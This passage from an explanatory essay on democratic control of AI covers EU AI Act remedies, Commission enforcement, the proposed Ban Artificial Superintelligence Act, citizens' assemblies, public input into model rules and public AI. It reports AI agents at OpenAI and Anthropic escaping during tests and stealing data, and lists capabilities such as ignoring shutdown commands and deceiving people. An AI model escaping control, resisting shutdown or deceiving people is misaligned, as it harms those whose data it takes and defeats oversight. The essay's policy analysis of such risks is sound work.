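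Standards offer little support for the argument that delegating the details is faster than legislating. CEN and CENELEC took more than three years to deliver one standard, while Parliament and the Council took just over three years to turn the Commission's proposal into the AI Act. The code of practice supports the argument better, since it went from a first draft in November 2024 to a final text in about eight months.

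Expertise is a stronger reason to delegate, at least for technical questions such as measuring how quickly reviewers stop paying attention. But it does not justify delegating value judgements, and Giorgi objects to letting private organisations make decisions about fundamental rights.

*Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance* accepts that delegating decisions to experts is not wrong in itself, and cites central banking as a precedent. But people can find out who runs the European Central Bank, and its president regularly answers questions in the European Parliament, whereas CEN and CENELEC will not publish the names of the people writing the AI standards in JTC 21. If lawmakers want experts to make such decisions, they could at least require similar openness.

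### What a rejected applicant can do

Suppose an applicant suspects that the CV tool marked her down for a two-year gap in employment when she was ill. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, she can ask the supermarket for a clear explanation of the tool's role in the decision and the main reasons for the outcome. This right applies to most uses in Annex III, if the decision seriously affects a person who believes it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. She probably can't use the right until the high-risk rules start in December 2027.

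An explanation might show that no recruiter opened her CV. But the supermarket does not have to reconsider her application, and she learns nothing about how other disabled applicants fared, which she would need to know to show a pattern of discrimination.

She can also complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85, as can anyone else with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act. The authority can demand documents, order the firm to correct the tool or take it off the market, and impose fines. Fines for most breaches of the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

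The applicant has much less power. The market surveillance authority must take her complaint into account, but it cannot award her compensation or an interview. The Act also sets no deadline for a reply and gives her no right to a decision. Under EU data protection law, by contrast, a person can go to court if the data protection authority ignores a complaint for three months.

Article 27 gives people who deal with public agencies some protection before anything goes wrong. It requires a benefits agency to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights, including who the system might harm, how staff will oversee it and how people can complain. The agency must send the results to the market surveillance authority and, in most cases, publish a summary in a public database. An honest assessment might have made the Dutch tax office think about what happened to the parents its model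 selected. But an agency does not have to consult claimants, and it can use the system even if the assessment finds serious risks.

The rejected applicant's best chance may be her national equality body. Article 77 gives public bodies that protect fundamental rights access to the documents that providers and deployers must keep under the Act. If the documents do not show whether anyone has violated those rights, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. The test could show how the tool treats disabled applicants as a group, which no single applicant could find out. This evidence could be very useful in court, because under EU discrimination law an employer must prove that it did not discriminate once a claimant has established facts that suggest it did. However, the equality body needs enough staff to understand the documents, and it has no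 power to ban the tool.

None of this helps someone whom an intelligence service's software has flagged as a threat. Article 2 excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company operates it. If the police use the same software to investigate ordinary crimes, the Act applies to that use. Otherwise, the person has to rely on national law and human rights courts, and may never find out that the software exists.

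In September 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output unless the company disproved it. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

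A revised Product Liability Directive covers software that goes on sale after 9 December 2026. It requires manufacturers to compensate people for injuries or property damage caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. This would help a patient injured by a faulty diagnostic program, but it does not cover being turned down for a job. The applicant would have to sue under discrimination law or her country's general liability rules, without the help the withdrawn directive would have given her.

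If she objects to any employer ranking people by software, her only course is to persuade lawmakers to change the Act.

### The Commission and the AI companies

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from developers, evaluate their models, order them to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or remove it from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore direct and halt the use of these models in the EU, but it has less control over their release, because developers do not need its approval first.

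The first big test of these powers concerns the hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. In October 2026 the Commission sent both companies requests for information, seeking more detail about the break-ins and asking whether they had affected organisations based in the EU. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, citing Bloomberg, that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies.

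The companies may have a good defence. The Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, and their agents escaped during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers internal research. If it doesn't, the Commission has the least power over unreleased models, which are the ones that most worry the companies' own employees. If the Commission does impose a fine, the companies can challenge it in the EU's courts.

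Other people have few ways to make the Commission act. Under the Act, firms that build products on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office about the model's developer, and a panel of independent scientists can warn the office about a dangerous model. The Act gives no equivalent right to someone whose data an escaped agent has stolen. Members of the European Parliament can ask the Commission why it has not opened a case but cannot order an investigation.

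## Ways to give citizens control over AI

A job applicant can complain about a CV tool under the AI Act, and someone whose data an AI agent has stolen can write to a member of the European Parliament, but neither can make anyone stop. Reformers have proposed several ways to give citizens more power: a law against the most dangerous AI, a supervisor independent of the government, assemblies of people chosen by lot, public input into the rules a model follows, and AI that the public builds for itself. Governments and companies have tried some of these on a small scale.

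### A law against a kind of AI

Voters can stop a kind of AI most directly by electing a legislature that outlaws it. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced a bill to do this in the United States, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Three weeks earlier, Sanders's office said in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that the bill aimed to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control".

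The bill treats AI differently depending on what it can do and how much computing went into it:

| Kind of AI | Definition | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Permanent ban |
| AI with a "precursor" trait | A system with any of six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, such as being able to automate AI research | Ban |
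| Advanced AI | A system trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations | A pause, then permission from a new department |

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) explains that the pause would start immediately and last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. The company would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

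The bans would also cover systems that a company developed or used only internally, including the unreleased models that worry employees at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the department would monitor the most capable systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as ignoring a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence. A board of experts would advise the department. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

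Some employees of AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. But Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

The definitions are the bill's weakest part. The six precursor traits include being able to hack into computers, deceive people, modify one's own functions and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The sponsors themselves said in September that today's models can hack and automate research to build smarter AI. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) concludes that the bill would outlaw systems the leading companies have already built. Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs,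 but a model good at medical research may also be good at AI research.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. This matters for democratic control because a vaguely defined crime gives power to whoever decides which cases to prosecute. If nearly every advanced model can deceive people to some extent, an administration could charge a company it disliked and leave the others alone.

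The definition of superintelligence would also be hard to apply. If a model beats people in 60 tests out of 100, whether it does so in "most domains" depends on who chose the tests and whether the people were specialists or members of the public. The sponsors' summary had set a lower bar, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The 10<sup>25</sup> threshold is much easier to check, and the EU's AI Act uses the same number to identify the most capable models. But it measures the computing that went into a system rather than its danger, and developers keep finding ways to make systems more capable with the same amount of computing.

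Some supporters of strict regulation oppose the ban. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the Senate in 2023 that the United States needed an AI agency, and he is open to a pause lasting years. On the day of the announcement, before the full text was available, Marcus (2026) wrote in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that a permanent ban by one country was too broad and would guarantee that the United States fell behind. He preferred the physicist Anthony Aguirre's wording, which would let companies develop systems of greater combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only after showing a capable independent authority that the systems were under control.

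Aguirre's rule resembles the way governments approve medicines, and it gives companies a reason to invest in safety research, since success would earn them permission. It also moves the decision from Congress to the authority, whose officials could allow superintelligence once they were satisfied with the evidence, even if most voters still opposed it. The ban would instead require elected politicians to vote before anyone could build superintelligence. The ban might not last, because any later Congress could repeal it.

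China presents another problem, which Sanders compares to nuclear arms control. He told Cappelletti that Ronald Reagan "was smart enough to understand" that he had to negotiate with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. The bill would direct the new department to pursue international agreements with the State Department's help. But the bill's pause would begin before there was a treaty, whereas Reagan kept building American weapons while he waited for one.

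Casar now also wants a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, limited to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thinks it might attract Republican votes. The bill would still need to define recursive self-improvement, which the longer bill does not do. METR, which tests AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. Since AI is already helping to improve AI, Congress would have to decide how much of this to allow.

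The new department would also be politically vulnerable, because its head would be a Cabinet member whom the president could dismiss. A president who wanted faster AI development could quickly staff the department with people who would write lenient rules, and the pause would end.

### A supervisor outside the government's control

Bogiatzis-Gibbons tries to solve this problem, at least for AI that governments use, with an idea from Sun Yat-sen, the first president of the Republic of China. Sun thought a state needed five branches of government instead of three. One of the added branches, the "control" branch, would audit officials, censure or impeach them, and order corrections. Sun did not want to leave these powers to the legislature, because a majority opposed to the president might use them too often and a majority allied with the president might never use them.

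The power to order corrections is the important one for AI, because a court that punishes an official may leave the official's software running. A control branch could stop or restrict a system, or require changes to it, within limits set by law. Sun also wanted voters to elect the branch's members.

Taiwan has such a branch, the Control Yuan, but its members are not elected. The president nominates them and parliament approves them. A separate branch can also still be vulnerable. In January 2025, the opposition majority in Taiwan's parliament cut most of the Control Yuan's operating budget.

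Few countries will rewrite their constitutions because of AI, so Bogiatzis-Gibbons suggests an agency whose board is appointed by the legislature and can be dismissed only for good cause. The board might include representatives of the groups concerned. In the United States, the Supreme Court's recent decisions on the president's power to dismiss officials would make even such an agency difficult to set up.

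Independent supervision was not enough to prevent the harm in the Dutch benefits scandal. The Dutch data protection authority was independent of the cabinet, but it published its findings on the tax office's use of nationality only in 2020, after the harm was done. A supervisor also has to know that a system exists, have enough staff to inspect it and be required to act on what it finds. A public register would help supervisors find out which systems exist.

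The people who oversee an AI system every day need supervision too. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, starts from research showing that human overseers are unreliable, because they may lack the necessary skills or have incentives to do the job badly. He separates oversight that is part of a decision, as when a benefit claim is refused only once an official signs the refusal, from oversight that corrects a decision the system has already made. He then proposes six principles, taken from the ways democracies guard against bad rulers. In a benefits agency that uses a fraud detector, they could work like this:

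- **Justification:** An official who suspends a payment must write down why, and may not simply cite the software's score.
- **Periodical mandates:** Officials oversee the detector for a fixed term, after which somebody else takes over.
- **Collective decisions:** Two officials have to agree before a family loses its income.
- **Limited competence:** The officials who review cases cannot also change the detector's settings.
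- **Justiciability and accountability:** Claimants can take a decision to court, and officials answer for theirs.
- **Transparency:** The agency publishes how often its officials overrule the detector.

Such rules cost money, but perhaps less than agencies fear. If a detector flagged 28,000 people a year and two officials each spent half an hour on every case, the reviews would take 28,000 hours, or the work of about 18 full-time staff. That is a small expense if the officials catch thousands of false alarms.

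Laux's principles improve on the AI Act's heavy reliance on training overseers because he assumes that even a trained overseer will sometimes fail. Claimants would get better decisions from a system like this, but they would still have no part in deciding whether the agency should use a fraud detector.

### Assemblies chosen by lot

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and within days had to take him back. In *We need to democratize AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas argue that the board failed partly because it lacked the legitimacy to give binding orders. Four board members made a decision of great public importance and explained it only vaguely. Landemore and Tasioulas think that those who run such a company must at least give reasons for their decisions, and they want citizens' assemblies to hold AI companies to account.

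The organisers of a citizens' assembly invite a large number of people at random, then choose members from those who accept so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, region and education. The members hear from experts with different views, discuss the question in small groups and vote on recommendations. They don't need to raise campaign money or win re-election.

Bogiatzis-Gibbons proposes a system of such bodies. A national assembly would decide what AI may be used for in general and which values it should respect. A successor would meet periodically to consider whether new technology required revisiting these decisions, but it would not be permanent, because a permanent assembly might compete with parliament. Other assemblies would set rules for particular fields. One on care for the elderly might include old people, care-home managers and staff, people who look after relatives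 at home, and perhaps a few AI companies. Groups left out of an assembly could contest their exclusion. Ideally, the decisions would bind governments and companies, because otherwise officials could use an assembly to deflect complaints.

Taiwan has tried something close to this on a narrower question. In March 2024 its Ministry of Digital Affairs asked what to do about online scams, many of which used AI-generated videos of famous people to sell fake investments. The ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen numbers and selected about 450 people from those who volunteered. They met by video in small groups for a day. Among other things, they wanted platforms to verify who was paying for an advertisement and to share liability when a victim lost money. That July, parliament passed an anti-fraud law with provisions on both.

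This result came unusually quickly, but the assembly was not its only cause. Scams were already a big political issue, and the ministry had chosen a question it was willing to act on.

A British experiment in November 2023 had less effect. While governments met at Bletchley Park for a summit on AI safety, the campaign group Connected by Data brought together eleven randomly selected people as a People's Panel on AI. After several days of talks and discussions, the panel recommended a global body for AI that included citizens, a central role for citizens in British AI policy, and training for workers whose jobs would change. The government had not commissioned the panel and had no duty to respond to it.

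Eleven people are also too few to represent a country. If organisers drew them purely at random, a group that made up 10% of the population would have a 31% chance of being left out. With 100 members, that chance would be less than one in 30,000. Organisers can reserve places to avoid such gaps, but only for characteristics they think of in advance. People who agree to spend several weekends discussing AI are also probably more interested in it than people who ignore the invitation.

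It is harder to decide how much power an assembly should have. Voters can't remove its members, so an assembly that could ban a product by itself would fail one of the tests of democratic control. Ireland found a good solution when it considered abortion, which was to let an assembly make a recommendation and voters decide. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion, and in 2018 66% of voters backed this in a referendum. If politicians decide what to do with an assembly's proposals instead, they can break their promises. President Emmanuel Macron of France promised to pass on the proposals of 150 citizens on climate policy "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others.

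A parliament could follow Ireland's example and promise to hold a vote on whatever a citizens' assembly recommended. Job applicants who object to any employer ranking people by software would then at least get their question onto the agenda, which they could never do through the EU's consultations on trustworthy AI.

### Letting the public write a model's rules

Some companies have invited the public to help set the rules for how a model should behave. Anthropic trains Claude partly with a "constitution", a set of principles that a model uses to judge and revise its own answers. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to find out what would happen if the public wrote a constitution.

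Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). They recruited about 1,000 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, sex, income and region. On the website Polis, participants voted on proposed rules and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Software sorted the participants into two groups with different opinions, and the researchers built the public constitution from statements that both groups tended to support. This method left out some important disagreements, such as whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty.

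About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's principles put more emphasis on impartiality and on meeting the needs of people with disabilities, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. The researchers then trained one small model on each constitution and compared them:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Language and mathematics | About equal |
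| Helpfulness and harmlessness, as people judged them in conversation | About equal |
| Social bias, in nine categories such as age, disability and race | The publicly written constitution produced less bias in all nine |
| Political opinions | Similar |

The public's rules reduced stereotyping without measurably reducing the model's ability. This is good evidence that ordinary people can write usable rules for a model, but weaker evidence about whose values the model ended up with, because the political results were so similar. The results of one experiment with small models also may not hold for a much larger one.

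The researchers also had a lot of discretion. They removed duplicates and statements they considered irrelevant, hateful or impossible to implement, combined similar ones and reworded the rest for training. Any such exercise needs editing, but the participants had no vote on the edited version. Participants also could not choose which model to train, whether to release it or who might buy it.

Anthropic kept control of Claude's constitution after the experiment. It used one principle from the experiment, about respect for people with disabilities, in the Claude 3 models of March 2024. In January 2026 it published a new, much longer constitution, written by its own staff with advice from outside experts and comments from earlier Claude models. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people how its models should behave. It compared their answers with its rulebook and changed some of the rules,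 but the company decided which changes to make.

Public input of this kind can improve a product, and companies should probably use more of it. But someone who wants Anthropic to stop developing more powerful models cannot express that as a rule for Claude's answers.

### AI that the public builds

In *Build AI by the People, for the People* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders propose that governments build their own AI models, develop them openly and make them available to everyone. These models would exist alongside private ones as an alternative, and would not need to make a profit.

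Public development of AI differs from Senator Sanders's plan for the public to own shares in the largest AI companies. A shareholder gets money and perhaps a vote in an existing business, while a public developer can choose what to build. Bogiatzis-Gibbons points out that many AI systems depend on open-source software and publicly subsidised technology, which weakens the claim that a company's property rights should settle every question about those systems.

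In September 2025, for example, two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a language model that anyone can download and use. They also published its training data and code. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, from more than 1,000 languages, and left out websites whose owners had told AI companies not to collect their content.

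On general tests of language and knowledge, Apertus roughly matched Llama 3.1, a model of the same size that Meta had released fourteen months earlier. It was weaker at mathematics and programming than the leading commercial models of 2025, which have improved greatly since. Training Apertus took about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, by a standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token (6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion). This is below the threshold in both the AI Act and the Sanders-Casar bill.

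A Swiss hospital that wants to summarise letters without sending them to an American company may find Apertus good enough. Researchers can also examine how Apertus's training data affected its answers, which they cannot do with most commercial models. Public AI is more useful for this kind of independence from companies than for competing with the most capable systems, since no parliament is likely to spend as much on computing as the leading companies.

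Public ownership alone also does not make a model democratic. University researchers decided how to build Apertus, and Swiss voters had no direct say. A government could use a public model for propaganda, although outsiders could notice this more easily if the government published the training data. Because anyone can download Apertus, its makers cannot withdraw it if somebody discovers a dangerous use.

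A public developer can refuse to build, for example, a tool for ranking job applicants, but it cannot stop a private firm from building one.

### The case against more participation

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich thinks many of these proposals are misguided. In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, he opposes the call for more people to participate more directly in more decisions about AI. He has nothing against democracy, but he thinks that "democratizing" has come to mean participation and that participation is often a poor way to govern.

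His first argument is that much AI does not need public authorisation. States need it because they force people to obey, but a company that recommends films does not force anyone. The argument is right about films but less convincing about an employer's CV-screening tool or a model that can break into a stranger's computer.

Himmelreich also argues that new participatory bodies would duplicate existing ones. Parliaments, courts and regulators already have the authority to govern AI, and an assembly that contradicted parliament might weaken an institution that voters can control. Bogiatzis-Gibbons replies that a law can give an assembly its mandate and limit its task and duration. In Taiwan and Ireland, assemblies worked with the existing institutions, and parliament or the voters made the final decision. Himmelreich's argument is much stronger against a permanent assembly that could make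 law itself.

Participation also takes time, and some people have more of it than others. An assembly of 100 people that meets for six weekends uses 1,200 days of its members' time, not counting experts and staff. A government may run thousands of algorithms, so it could not hold an assembly on each. If it relied on volunteers instead, a retired engineer would find it easier to attend than a single parent with two jobs, and the rules might favour people who were already well off. Organisers can reduce this unfairness, but not remove it, by paying members, providing childcare and reserving assemblies for broad questions, such as whether welfare agencies may use fraud prediction at all.

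Finally, the public may overlook things. Participants might concentrate on a frightening but unlikely danger and neglect a dull one, or forget people who are not in the room, including foreigners and future generations. They might also lack the knowledge to use their power, which would leave the experts who brief them in charge. To guard against this, Bogiatzis-Gibbons suggests staff from several disciplines and hearings in which experts face hostile questions. Expert bodies can overlook things too. The EU's expert group mentioned AI that nobody could control only in a footnote.

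Himmelreich argues persuasively that more participation is not always more democratic. A thousand people who vote on how a chatbot should behave have less control over AI than a parliament that can close a data centre. But his preference for existing institutions assumes those institutions will act, and the US Congress has so far done little about the most capable models. A citizens' assembly can be worth holding if it makes politicians address a question they would rather avoid.

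### Which proposals can stop a project

The proposals differ most in whether anyone could use them to say no to an AI system. The supermarket's CV tool and a dangerous model that a company keeps for its own use illustrate this.

| Proposal | Who decides | Could it stop the CV tool? | Could it stop the unreleased model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, then a new department | Only if the tool relied on a banned or paused model | Yes |
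| Independent supervisor | A board or elected body | Only if its remit included private companies | Only if its remit included private companies |
| Laux's rules for human oversight | Overseers and those who check them | No, but they could correct individual rejections | No, but they could catch some of its mistakes |
| Citizens' assembly | Its members recommend; a government or the voters usually decide | Only with a binding mandate or a willing parliament | The same, and probably too slowly in an emergency |
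| Public input into a model's rules | The developer | No | No |
| Public AI | The public body that builds it | No, but a public employer could choose another tool | No |

The White House accord belongs near the bottom of such a table, since a company's own board would decide whether to stop.

The powers to stop a project also work at different speeds. A supervisor with inspectors and a legal mandate could order a company to shut down a model within days. Congress would need months to pass a ban, and an assembly would need months to reach a recommendation. It therefore makes sense for citizens to discuss which uses of AI they will accept, a legislature to turn their answer into law, and a supervisor to enforce that law without waiting for either to act again.

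Each of these bodies also represents only people within its own jurisdiction, though its decisions can affect people elsewhere. An American ban could take away the model that a CV tool in Rotterdam runs on. The Dutch applicants ranked by the tool would have no vote on that ban, or on a decision by Congress to let the companies go ahead.
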